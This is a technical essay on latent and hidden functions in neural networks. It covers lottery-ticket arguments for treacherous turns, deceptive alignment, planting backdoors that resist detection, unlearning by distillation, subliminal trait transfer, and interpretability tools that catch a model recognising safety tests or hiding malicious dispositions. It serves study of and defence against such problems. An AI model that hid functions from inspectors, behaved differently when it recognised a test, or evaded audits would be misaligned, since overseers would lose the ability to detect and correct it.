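
Demski uses "deception" more loosely, for any system that hides something and knows more than it reveals. One example is GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, which continues a prompt full of spelling mistakes with more spelling mistakes, although it can spell. For the lottery ticket argument, however, the working definition is the "treacherous turn", in which a system appears aligned until an opportune moment and then changes its behaviour. This definition covers only behaviour. It doesn't require a goal, a plan or any understanding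 of training, so a network with a backdoor could meet it.

### The argument in four steps

The argument compares two ways of training the same random network:

1. Let T be the training that the developers actually use.
2. A clever enough developer could design another training regime, T′, under which the network does nearly or exactly the same thing on T but behaves malignly on some other examples.
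3. By lottery ticket reasoning, the ticket that makes T′ work is already in the network at the start, even if the developers only ever use T.
4. That ticket also does well on T, so training on T could pick it out as readily as a benign one.

Suppose T consists of photographs of road signs with correct labels, and T′ adds photographs of stop signs with a yellow sticker, labelled as speed limits. Both regimes start from the same random weights θ₀, so anything θ₀ contains is present in both. Step 2 is the best supported of the four, because researchers who study data poisoning plant backdoors in this way. These backdoors show that T′ can produce a bad behaviour, but a classifier that misreads signs with stickers is far from an agent. The argument supports a conclusion about deceptive agents only if some T′ could also produce a capable system with aims of its own.

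Demski first devised the argument to discredit one form of the lottery ticket hypothesis by showing that this form led to a silly conclusion. The existence of T′ alone did not seem enough reason to expect training on T to produce a treacherous turn. On reflection, Demski became less sure that the conclusion was silly.

If the argument is true, it is a problem for "basin of attraction" arguments about corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it. Paul Christiano introduced the idea that a roughly corrigible agent would help its overseers make later versions more corrigible, as a ball near the bottom of a bowl rolls inwards. According to *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a critical essay from December 2025, this idea motivates much current alignment research, in which engineers test for problems and then design fixes.

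Like a proof by induction, a basin argument has two parts: the system must start in a good region, and training must keep it there. Demski thought most proposals focused on the second part and assumed that a random network is at least not actively deceptive. The four steps cast doubt on that assumption. They are a weaker objection to Christiano's version, which starts from an agent that is already roughly corrigible and therefore already trained.

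### Which lottery ticket hypothesis?

Step 3 depends on what "ticket" means. In Frankle and Carbin's original hypothesis, a ticket is a subnetwork that trains well on its own, and it may do nothing useful before training. The tickets for T and T′ could then be the same subnetwork, which would not be deceptive until someone trained it on the examples with stickers.

The strong lottery ticket theorems support step 3 much better. If a deceptive network exists and the random network is sufficiently larger, some mask almost certainly turns the random weights into a close copy of the deceptive network. Pensia and colleagues used about 21 random weights for each weight they copied. At that rate, a random network with a trillion weights would have masks for networks of up to about 50 billion weights. Whether these include a capable deceptive agent depends on how small such an agent can be.

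The same theorems do not support step 4, because a supermask subnetwork works only when the mask cuts its connections to the rest of the network. Without the mask, its neurons also receive input through those connections and respond quite differently. If none of them responds to dogs, for instance, nothing in ordinary training would strengthen them as parts of a dog detector. Edge-popup finds such subnetworks because it runs the network with the mask applied, which SGD on the weights never does.

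Step 4 would be more plausible if tickets already worked inside the whole network. In *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, John Wentworth quotes a popular description from Daniel Kokotajlo that says they do. In it, a subnetwork is already decent at the task at the start, and training reinforces it and dampens the others. Wentworth found this implausible for anything as complicated as recognising dogs, since modern networks are big, "but not that big". A random network might well have a few neurons that respond to edges, but the number of possible functions grows so fast with their complexity that it cannot have a neuron ready for each.

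### Tickets as small changes to the weights

Wentworth proposed a different kind of ticket. Suppose training changes the starting weights θ₀ by a small amount Δθ. The trained network's output is then approximately

f(x; θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Δθ · ∇f(x; θ₀)

where ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how fast the output rises with each weight, measured at the start. For a network with two weights, f(x) = uwx, and starting values u = 1 and w = 2, the output is 2x and the list is (2x, x). Raising both weights by 0.1 should give 2x + 0.2x + 0.1x = 2.3x, and the exact answer is 2.31x. Raising both by 1 should give 5x, but the exact answer is 6x, so the approximation is good only for small changes.

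Each possible Δθ gives one function on the right-hand side. Together these functions make up the parameter tangent space, and in Wentworth's version they are the lottery tickets. Wentworth concluded from research by Mingard and others that the weights of large networks move very little in training. If so, the approximation holds throughout, and training in effect searches the tangent space. Many functions in it fit the training data perfectly, and SGD picks one of them more or less at random. Wentworth was not confident enough in this picture to bet on it against an expert.

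This version supports step 3 in a weak sense. If training on T′ also moves the weights only slightly, then the malign function is in the tangent space from the start. But a tangent-space ticket is a change to the weights, not a subnetwork, and that change, Δθ, is zero before training. A small change to the weights could then produce the malign function, but no part of the untrained network computes it yet.

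Step 4 seems to follow if SGD really picks at random from everything that fits. The formula itself suggests otherwise. When the approximation is exact, each step of SGD on T changes Δθ by a combination of the lists ∇f(xₙ; θ₀) for the training examples xₙ. Suppose that a benign change and a malign one give the same outputs on all of T, and let d be the difference between them. Then

d · ∇f(xₙ; θ₀) = 0 for every training example xₙ,

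so d is at right angles to every step that training on T can take.

For example, suppose a network has two weights, and the list is (1, 0) for its one training input and (0, 1) for its one trigger input. Training has to raise the output on the training input by 1. Changing the weights by (1, 0) does this. Changing them by (1, 5) does too, but it also raises the output on the trigger input by 5. Training on the training input alone moves only the first weight, so it produces the change (1, 0). Producing (1, 5) requires examples of the trigger, which only T′ provides.

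The random element in this picture is θ₀, and training on T does not change the output it gives on the trigger. Real inputs, however, overlap. If the trigger's list were (0.6, 0.8), the same training would raise its output by 0.6. Training on T can therefore produce unwanted behaviour on other inputs, as poor generalisation always can, but it has no particular tendency to produce the behaviour that T′ would have planted. The random outputs left over from θ₀ are also unlikely to form a competent plan.

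| Meaning of "ticket" | Is the ticket for T′ there at the start? (step 3) | Could training on T pick it out? (step 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork that trains well alone | Yes, but not yet deceptive | Yes, but T would not make it deceptive |
| Subnetwork that works under a mask | Yes, if the network is large enough | No reason to expect it |
| Subnetwork that already works in the whole network | Only for very simple functions | Yes |
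| Small change to all the weights | Yes, within reach | Only if it is also the change that T favours |

No row supports both steps for a complicated deceptive agent. The argument is persuasive mainly when the word "ticket" changes meaning between them.

### Objections and replies

One commenter on Demski's post suggested that deceptive tickets might be present but outnumbered. Suppose that 1,000 tickets do equally well on T and ten of them are deceptive. If training strengthens them all equally and they jointly determine the output, the benign tickets will normally outweigh the deceptive ones. If training picks a single ticket at random, the network has a 1 per cent chance of being deceptive. Demski accepted that this could be an adequate answer if the mathematics worked out for a particular basin argument, and asked only that people who make such arguments address the starting point.

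The same commenter also suggested that the ticket might become deceptive because of T′, rather than being deceptive already. By analogy, someone could perhaps brainwash you to become violent when you hear a codeword and act normally otherwise. The "ticket" that makes this possible is just you as you are now, and without the brainwashing the codeword has no effect. Demski agreed that this explanation fits the original lottery ticket hypothesis and would relieve the worry, but thought it fit the tangent space version less well. It seems to fit that version too in the exact linear case, since the malign part of the change has to come from the extra examples in T′.

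Another objection was that training would protect and strengthen deception only in a network that was already competent at it. A person who lies badly gains nothing by lying. Similarly, a faint tendency to deceive would not improve a network's score, so SGD could remove it as easily as strengthen it. Demski agreed, adding that the level of competence required would differ between training methods and that a basin argument has to take this into account.

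In a separate discussion of a summary of the post, one participant drew a stronger conclusion from the tangent space version than Demski had. They argued that we should expect deception if training discards every ticket that scores less than perfectly and picks one of the rest at random, and if high-scoring deceptive agents outnumber high-scoring aligned ones. The most sweeping objection came in reply: a rock "contains" many deceptive agents in the same sense, because anyone who views it as a giant mixture of computations can find some that implement a deceptive agent.

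As with the philosophers' rock and supermasks, nearly all the information about the agent comes from the interpretation or the mask. But nothing will ever activate the agents in a rock, whereas training changes a network, and deceptive subnetworks would matter if training reliably favoured them. The rock objection therefore rebuts arguments based only on the presence of deceptive subnetworks, but leaves open whether training selects them.

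### Does training select or build?

In the exact linear case, two copies of a network that start from the same weights and see the same data in different orders should move toward the same solution. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues got results consistent with this for a small network on MNIST, but copies of their larger image classifiers reached different solutions unless they first shared a short period of training. If these larger networks have a fixed set of tickets, the data from that early training helped determine it.

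Other results suggest that training changes what a network computes internally. Srivastava and colleagues recorded which units switched on and off for different inputs, and the patterns showed visible structure only after training. Very small weight changes in a ReLU network would leave most units switching on and off for the same inputs. The weights in Frankle and Carbin's winning tickets also moved further than the networks' other weights.

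Evidence from language models also suggests that abilities develop during training. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper on how training data shape models, describes large models as starting out unorganised and gradually acquiring structure. In Gröger and colleagues' experiments with OLMo-2-7B, a constant shift brought out few languages at an early checkpoint and most of them at a later one, which fits this description. So does the failure of random weight changes on untrained models. If the abilities had been present in the starting weights, these methods should have worked better early on.

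Training still works partly by selection. In Bebchuk and Shavit's tiny logic networks, patterns close to the final ones were present at initialization. Random initialization can therefore supply fragments that training uses, but these are far less than a complete agent that hides its aims.

### What training favours

*how likely are malign priors over objectives aborted wip*, an unfinished forum post, gives a version of the worry about deception that doesn't depend on lottery tickets or any other claim about the starting weights. Many different goals would lead an agent that understands its situation to behave well in training, because good behaviour gets it deployed and gives it power to pursue its goal later, whereas few goals involve behaving well for its own sake. Training that selects for good behaviour might therefore be more likely to produce agents that behave well for instrumental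 reasons.

Counting goals is weak evidence unless training is equally likely to produce each of them, and it isn't. When several models behave identically in training, which one training produces depends on the method's inductive biases, the kinds of solution it tends to favour. Suppose that training favours simple functions, so that each extra bit of description length halves a function's chances. A network that does everything T requires and also has a planted response to a trigger needs extra bits for the trigger and the response. If these come to 100 bits, the function with the backdoor is about 10³⁰ times less likely than the one without it. Training on T is therefore unlikely to find a backdoor like the one in step 2 unless T rewards it in some way.

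A deceptive agent in Hubinger's sense might escape this penalty. Its good behaviour in training could follow from a simple goal and knowledge it needs anyway, so its description might be shorter than that of an agent whose own goals match what the developers want. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* makes this case for a world in which nearly all training runs produce similar models. A preference for fast computation would favour the honest agent, which doesn't have to work out each time how to appear honest, but Hubinger doubts that training with such a preference could be competitive. Hubinger also expects deception if the outcome depends on the path training takes, because SGD can give an existing goal a longer horizon more easily than it can make the model aim at exactly what the developers intended.

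These arguments about untrained networks came up again in a 2026 forum discussion of research on training language models with more text in which AI systems behave well. One participant argued that if a random transformer with a trillion weights does contain both an aligned superintelligence and a deceptive one, today's data probably won't change the ratio between them much. The participant said the important question is which systems developers actually produce, and different data can change that. Another replied that the research was about the range of characters a model learns from its training text, not about random networks. These characters include well-behaved and badly behaved AIs, and the amount of text about each shifts the balance between them. Using text about well-behaved AIs throughout the first phase of training had a more thorough effect than a quick fine-tune at the end.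 Developers can measure and alter this balance, but their choice of data doesn't affect which masks are available in the random starting weights.

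## Searching for a hidden function, and removing it without finding it

An inspector with full access to a trained network's weights may want to know whether it contains a latent function. If the inspector suspects a particular function and has n labelled examples of it, the question is whether some mask m satisfies

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ⊙m), yᵢ) < L

where ℓ measures the error on one example and L is the largest average error that still counts as performing the task. An inspector who suspects nothing in particular has no examples to put into this formula. The alternatives are to repeat the search for every function that might matter, or to alter the weights in various ways and watch for unusual behaviour.

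There are too many masks to try them all. The ResNet-50 layer whose weights have about 10 to the power 152,336 orderings also has about 10 to the power 11,097 masks. A computer testing a billion masks a second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10²⁶ of them.

A short key can make the search much smaller. Guo and colleagues assume that the inspector knows the hiding method and the suspected task, and lacks only the key. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to try. But they mention that the key could be a memorable password. If the password has only 40 bits of entropy, a thousand machines that each test a thousand keys a second would try every possibility in about 13 days.

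### Hard in the worst case

Guo and colleagues proved that deciding whether some reordering of a network's weights brings the average error below L is NP-complete. This means that a proposed reordering is quick to check, but a fast method for finding out whether one exists would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

The proof translates a known NP-complete puzzle, 1-in-3 satisfiability, into a question about reordering. The puzzle has variables v₁ to vₙ and a list of clauses, each with three terms. A term is a variable or its negation. The aim is to make each variable true or false so that every clause has exactly one true term. The translation works as follows:

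1. Take a linear model, h(x) = w·x, with one weight per variable. Set k of the weights to 1 and the rest to −1.
2. Read a weight of 1 as "true" and −1 as "false". Reordering the weights then changes which variables are true.
3. Turn each clause into an input, with 1 for each variable in it, −1 for each negated variable and 0 elsewhere. The correct output is always −1.

Each true term adds 1 to the output and each false term subtracts 1. A clause with no true terms therefore gives −3, and clauses with one, two or three give −1, 1 and 3. Only exactly one true term gives the correct output. For example, the clauses (v₁, v₂, v₃) and (not v₁, v₂, v₄) become the inputs (1, 1, 1, 0) and (−1, 1, 0, 1). With k = 1, there are four orderings to try:

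| Variable with weight 1 | Output for first clause | Output for second clause | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | −1 | −3 | 1 |
| v₂ | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| v₃ | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| v₄ | −3 | 1 | 2 |

Making only v₃ true solves the puzzle. A failed clause has an error of at least 2, so with m clauses the average error is either zero or at least 2/m. Setting L to 2/m makes the two questions equivalent, so a fast inspector could solve any such puzzle by trying each k from 0 to n.

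A similar argument works for masks. Suppose every weight is 1 and no clause contains a negation. The puzzle is still NP-complete under this restriction. If a mask keeps only the weights of the true variables, the masked model outputs the number of true terms in each clause, and the correct output is 1.

Unless every NP problem has a fast solution, these proofs rule out a fast method that works for every network and dataset, including ones built to encode puzzles. They don't show how hard the search is on typical trained networks. Subset sum is also NP-complete, yet Kumar and colleagues solved it quickly for every weight of a ResNet-50 because the target numbers were only 8 bits long. The proof also sets L so low that a single failed clause exceeds it, and a looser threshold may make the search much easier.

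An inspector may be able to tell that a network has a hidden function without searching for it. The most accurate version of Guo and colleagues' hidden networks stored separate normalisation parameters for each task, which would reveal that the network performed more than one task.

Guo and colleagues nevertheless describe detection as computationally infeasible, and a forum post about their work, *TrojanNet*, concludes that it "limits transparency". That goes further than the theorem. A commenter on the post raised a separate concern, which does not depend on the theorem, that people could hide circuits in ways that defeat interpretability methods that rely on networks dividing naturally into modules.

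### Too easy in practice

For a typical large network, the bigger problem is that a search may find a function nobody hid. Edge-popup finds good classifiers in random weights, and innocent networks can reach about 90 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when reordered. In matched comparisons, Guo and colleagues' hidden CIFAR-10 networks scored only 1.6 to 3.0 points higher than the reordered innocent ones, so the inspector's threshold has to fall within that gap.

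The random-weights control is one baseline for setting a threshold. Networks trained on unrelated tasks provide a stricter one, because they also have general features that help with many tasks. If a network without the hidden function is equally likely to take any place in a ranking with n control networks, the probability that it ranks first is 1/(n + 1), or 5 per cent with 19 controls.

A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent is too high if hidden functions are rare. Suppose that one network in 1,000 contains the function and the test catches every case. Among 100,000 networks, it correctly flags 100 and wrongly flags 4,995, so 98 per cent of the alarms are false. Testing for many functions requires an even lower rate. An inspector who checks for 200 functions, and accepts a 1 per cent risk of any false alarm on a network that contains none of them, needs a rate of 0.005 per cent for each function.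 The ranking method requires about 20,000 controls to reach that rate.

Limiting the search to masks that take few bits to specify also reduces false alarms. There are at most 2^b masks that take b bits to specify. A subnetwork whose answers are random gets n yes-or-no examples all right with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the expected number of accidental successes is at most 2^(b−n). For a mask of about 160 bits, like the one that removed a wrapper after fine-tuning, 300 examples make an accidental success practically impossible. If the mask could keep or remove each of 10 million weights independently, the inspector would need more than 10 million examples for the same assurance.

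Testing the mask on new examples takes less work and exposes accidental fits, but supermasks also pass that test, so the inspector still needs the control networks. An inspector who searches only for short masks will miss any function that requires a long one.

### When a defender can succeed

A hidden function is harder to find if someone planted it to evade inspection. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient test detects. In some simple models, this holds even when the test has full access to the weights and training data. The assumptions are that digital signatures are secure and that certain lattice and graph problems are hard. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026)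 extended the approach to modern image classifiers. They conjecture, but have not proved, that detecting backdoors in these classifiers is intractable.

This kind of secrecy depends on how the backdoor enters the model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker cannot achieve it if the model has to learn the rule that defines the trigger only from the labels of training examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get an equally accurate trigger detector. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn efficiently, the attacker's training will fail too.

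Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this result. The attacker's and defender's success rates rose together when the rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was hard to learn. The result assumes that the defender can obtain examples of the trigger, which may be difficult in practice. It concerns reconstructing the rule and does not address whether an inspector can tell that a model has a backdoor.

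Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, developed a more general theory of when defence is possible. Their defender does not have to judge a model in isolation, only to decide whether a particular input triggers a backdoor. The theory defines this as a game played with a class of functions that output 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a function f from the class and a distribution of inputs.
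2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to tell which.

Choosing the trigger at random in step 2 gives the defender a chance to tell the two cases apart. An attacker who could choose the trigger could make them look the same.

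With unlimited computing time, the defender's best probability of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ(dε) is a quantity proportional to dε, up to constant factors. The number d is the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. To win, the defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, few enough that f and f* probably agree on all of them. The defender then labels them with the function received, learns a new function from these labels, and checks whether it agrees with the original on the suspicious input. Repeating this many times and taking a majority vote reduces the effect of unlucky draws.

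If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the defender loses at most about 1.5 per cent of the time. For a fixed class of functions, rarer backdoors are easier to catch because a function that breaks its own pattern on very few inputs must be unusual. But the VC dimension of a neural network is usually at least as large as its number of weights. For a network with a billion weights, the guarantee is useful only against backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion.

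Defenders with limited computing time do worse. Christiano and colleagues proved that such defenders can still defend any class of functions that can be learned efficiently. They also proved that such defenders cannot defend the class of all reasonably small logic circuits, assuming that one-way functions exist and that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its behaviour.

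Defending against a backdoor can also be faster than learning the function that contains it. A decision tree reaches its answer by asking yes-or-no questions about the input. If inputs are uniformly random, only one in 2^k reaches a given answer k questions deep. A rare backdoor therefore involves a deep answer, while ordinary inputs seldom reach any deep answer. In a tree with 1,000 answers, for example, fewer than one random input in a million goes 30 questions deep. The defender only has to count the questions, without learning anything about the function as a whole.

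Christiano and colleagues call this kind of defence mechanistic because it relies on how the function computes its output. They studied backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment. They expect mechanistic defences to carry over better than learning-based ones, since ordinary learning would have produced the deception. In deceptive alignment, however, no rule forces the trigger to be random.

The game covers only behaviour that some input triggers. If a function is latent on all inputs, this defender has no behaviour to detect until someone changes the weights.

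### Removal without detection

It is sometimes possible to remove a hidden function without knowing whether it is there, just as washing your hands removes germs you cannot see. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use this comparison and illustrate it with a program P that adds and subtracts whole numbers, keeping only the last two digits. Suppose P is wrong on 15 per cent of inputs. To compute x + y, pick a random number u and compute

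P(P(x + u) + P(y − u))

For 38 + 47 with u = 71, P first computes 38 + 71 = 09 and 47 − 71 = 76, then 09 + 76 = 85, which is correct. Corrupting the answer to 38 + 47 gains an attacker nothing, because the user hardly ever asks P that question directly. If the errors are independent, all three steps are right about 61 per cent of the time, and taking the most common answer over many values of u makes mistakes very rare.

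The trick needs a known relationship between the correct answers to different questions. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that versions of it work for tasks where the true answers nearly follow a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple logical rules. They assume nothing about the model except what the user can check, such as its average accuracy. Nobody knows of such a relationship that covers everything a language model does.

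Adding random noise to the weights requires no such knowledge, but it can bring a hidden function out. In the network that computes a + b − b, changing the last two output weights from 1 and −1 to 1.1 and −0.8 gives a + 0.3b. This is why auditors use noise to reveal abilities. A silent function can also survive small amounts of noise and stay silent. Eggen and colleagues tried noise, pruning and limits on the size of weights against their planted backdoors, and none of these removed the backdoors without making the model unusable.

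Further training is no more reliable. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved that some planted backdoors survive it, and the experiments on fine-tuning and unlearning showed that it often hides an ability without removing it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds even when the training has an ideal target. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, and a second model on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English model's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they retrained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. The same happened with arithmetic, when they tried to remove multiplication and division.

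Two models can therefore behave almost identically even though one retains far more of an ability than the other, so testing outputs alone cannot establish that an ability is gone.

### Copying the behaviour into a fresh network

Lee and colleagues also trained a network with random starting weights to reproduce the English model's outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English model did. Training one network (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation. Because the student receives only the teacher's outputs and not its weights, two teachers that give identical outputs on the training inputs produce identical students, even if only one of the teachers contains a latent function.

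In practice the ideal teacher does not exist, so Lee and colleagues used models that had been through ordinary unlearning. The fresh students resisted relearning much better than their teachers, in some cases nearly as well as a model trained without the unwanted data. The result depended on how well the teacher had unlearned. In the arithmetic experiment, one teacher had 80 per cent accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3 per cent on multiplication and division. Another had 62 per cent on addition and subtraction and 6.8 per cent on multiplication and division, and its student was less resistant.

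Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. Their method, UNDO, replaces the weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is a list of fresh random weights, α sets the amount of damage and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 paired with a random value of −0.2 becomes 0.188. More damage gave more resistance to relearning but took longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation.

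UNDO worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, from which Lee and colleagues tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons. It made the knowledge harder to relearn, but general exam scores fell by 4.88 per cent on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The team suspects it did too little repair, since it used text equal to only 0.015 per cent of the original training data.

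Distillation can still pass on a backdoor if the training prompts contain the trigger. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, cite earlier findings that simple, rare triggers do not transfer when the prompts lack them. They distilled teachers that refused any request containing a rare string, and included the string in 150 of the 3,000 training prompts. As a control, they trained students on the same prompts without a teacher, using the refusal as the answer to those 150 prompts and human-written answers for the rest.

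For triggers at the end of the prompt, the Llama students' refusal rates with the trigger and with other short strings differed by 91 percentage points when the students had a teacher and 89 when they didn't, so they could learn the backdoor from the prompts alone. For the Qwen students, the difference was 51 points with a teacher and 1 without.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that refusal backdoors transfer weakly when the student is trained only on the teacher's text, and much more strongly when it is also trained on the teacher's scores for each possible token.

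### When teacher and student start alike

The reasoning about fresh students does not apply if the student starts from the teacher's original weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, in which the researchers instructed a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers from its output and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on them. The copy became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal, an effect called subliminal learning.

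A simple calculation suggests why a shared start matters. Let the student's weights be θ₀ and the teacher's θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is small, and let g be the list ∇f(x; θ₀) of how fast the output rises with each weight. The teacher's output on x is then higher than the student's by about Δ·g. One step of training to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by η(Δ·g)g, where η is the step size. The student's movement in the direction of Δ is proportional to

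η(Δ·g)²

which is never negative. Whatever the input is about, the step does not move the student away from the teacher's change, and that change includes the trait. As *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out, Cloud and colleagues' own theorem covers only a single step and does not guarantee that the effect lasts through a full training run.

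Later experiments gave conflicting results on how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small LoRA adapter. The effect also depended on context. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, one Qwen model mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent without a system prompt. The rate before training was 8.9 per cent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the effect mainly to the student model learning a steering vector, a fixed shift in its activations.

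In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find the effect when training all the weights of a small model, and also between models that started from different weights. The table gives results for Pythia models with 160 million parameters. Each increase is in the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal, compared with a matched control.

| What teacher and student share | Runs that beat every control | Median increase in those runs |
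|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A different start greatly weakens the effect but does not reliably prevent it, and the largest increase between models that shared neither was 61.1 points. This is partly because the trait leaves traces in the outputs. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often it used each number, 40 to 92 per cent of the effect remained when the models were the same. The teacher's preference also appeared in its answers to questions about animals, so these experiments do not show that a function that never affects the outputs can be passed on.

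*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a way to block inherited traits without knowing what they are. It relies on the observation that the weight change carrying a trait is nearly the same whatever data the student trains on. This method could be useful alongside UNDO, whose student is a damaged copy of its teacher. With α = 0.6, the student starts with 40 per cent of every weight's value. Lee and colleagues tested how quickly the student relearned the forgotten ability, but not whether it inherited other traits.

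## What interpretability and auditing tools would see

An inspector who cannot try every mask can still use existing tools for examining trained models. Hardly anyone has tested these tools on latent functions, but the three small networks give a rough idea of what each tool could find. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the cancelled network adds b and then subtracts it, and the silent network has a unit that computes ReLU(b − 10). The assembled network computes the larger of a and b from their sum and the distance between them.

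The most common tool is a behavioural test, which runs the whole network on many inputs and checks the outputs. By definition, it cannot find a function that is latent on those inputs, and no input makes b appear in the cancelled network's output.

### Reading activations

A probe does better on the cancelled network, because it can recover b from the activations. Jain and colleagues' probes succeeded in a similar real case, the fine-tuned model that could no longer report its count of a's. A probe can recover nothing from the silent unit's activation. The unit's sum before ReLU varies with b, but it contains no trace of the step the unit would carry out if it were on. In the assembled network, a probe finds only the parts the network needs for its normal work.

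A probe also needs labelled examples of whatever the auditor suspects. A sparse autoencoder does not. It approximates each list of activations x as a sum of learned directions d_j, each multiplied by an amount z_j:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

In the standard version, training reduces the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty on the total size of the z's, which keeps the number of directions active at once small. The cancelled network's activations are (0.8, 0.2, 0.2), which equal 0.8 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1, 1). A good autoencoder could therefore learn the direction (0, 1, 1), whose amount is always b. An inspector who noticed that this feature never affects the output would have a useful clue. The silent unit contributes only zeros, so no feature would represent it.

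This assumes that autoencoders find the features a network uses, and two studies cast doubt on that. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions with random weights. For 100 features from each autoencoder, a language model described what activated the feature, then used that description to judge whether highlighted words in new examples activated it. In the larger models, the descriptions were about as accurate for random weights as for trained ones. Accuracy fell to roughly chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a word new random numbers.

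Heap and colleagues suggest that text itself has a sparse structure, which random layers may preserve or amplify. The trained and random models did differ in the range of words that features responded to. In later layers, this range was wider in the trained models, while features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few words. A list of features with sensible descriptions is therefore weak evidence of what the model learned, and autoencoders need a random-weights control as much as mask searches do.

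*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, yet three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the best recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. If a hidden function's features are rare, an autoencoder could miss them even when they are active. On activations from real language models, autoencoders with partly random components scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

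Natural language autoencoders, which Bogdan, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) introduced at Anthropic, describe an activation in text instead of as a list of features. One language model writes the description, a second reconstructs the activation from it, and reinforcement learning trains the pair to make the reconstruction accurate. Leaving b out of the description would make the reconstruction of the cancelled network's activations less accurate, so training somewhat favors descriptions that include b, but it doesn't favor ones that mention a silent unit.

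Other methods start from a concept that the researcher chooses. In work that ScienceBlog describes, Mikhail Belkin of the University of California, San Diego, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and their colleagues located more than 500 concepts inside large language models, including a fear of buttons and the outlook of a conspiracy theorist, and strengthened or weakened them. Neuroscience News' *Ghost in the Machine* calls these concepts "hidden" and identifies the algorithm as the Recursive Feature Machine. The concepts were hidden in the sense that nobody had located them in the activations. A language model can discuss buttons or imitate a conspiracy theorist when asked, so the results are not evidence of latent functions.

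### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which lists the words that an activation tends to make a model say, now or later. For each layer ℓ, the method measures how a small change in the activations h_ℓ at one position would change the final layer's activations at that position and every later one. It averages these effects over positions and 1,000 prompts to give a matrix J_ℓ. The reading is then

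lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where norm rescales the activations, W_U is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The lens surfaced words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. These included "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to cater to the biases of the systems that scored it, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code. In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised a test. Removing those representations from the activations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not shown. Here deletion did reveal a behaviour, but it was applied to activations, and the model might behave the same way without the deletion if nothing suggested a test.

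However, the lens would probably miss an exactly cancelled function. Suppose the output of the cancelled network is the score for one token. The effects of its three activations on that score are 1, 1 and −1, so the two copies of b cancel and the lens gives 0.8 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.8, the same as the output. If other weights offset b only in some contexts, the average effect would not be zero and the lens could reveal it. The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model.

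### Splitting the weights into parts

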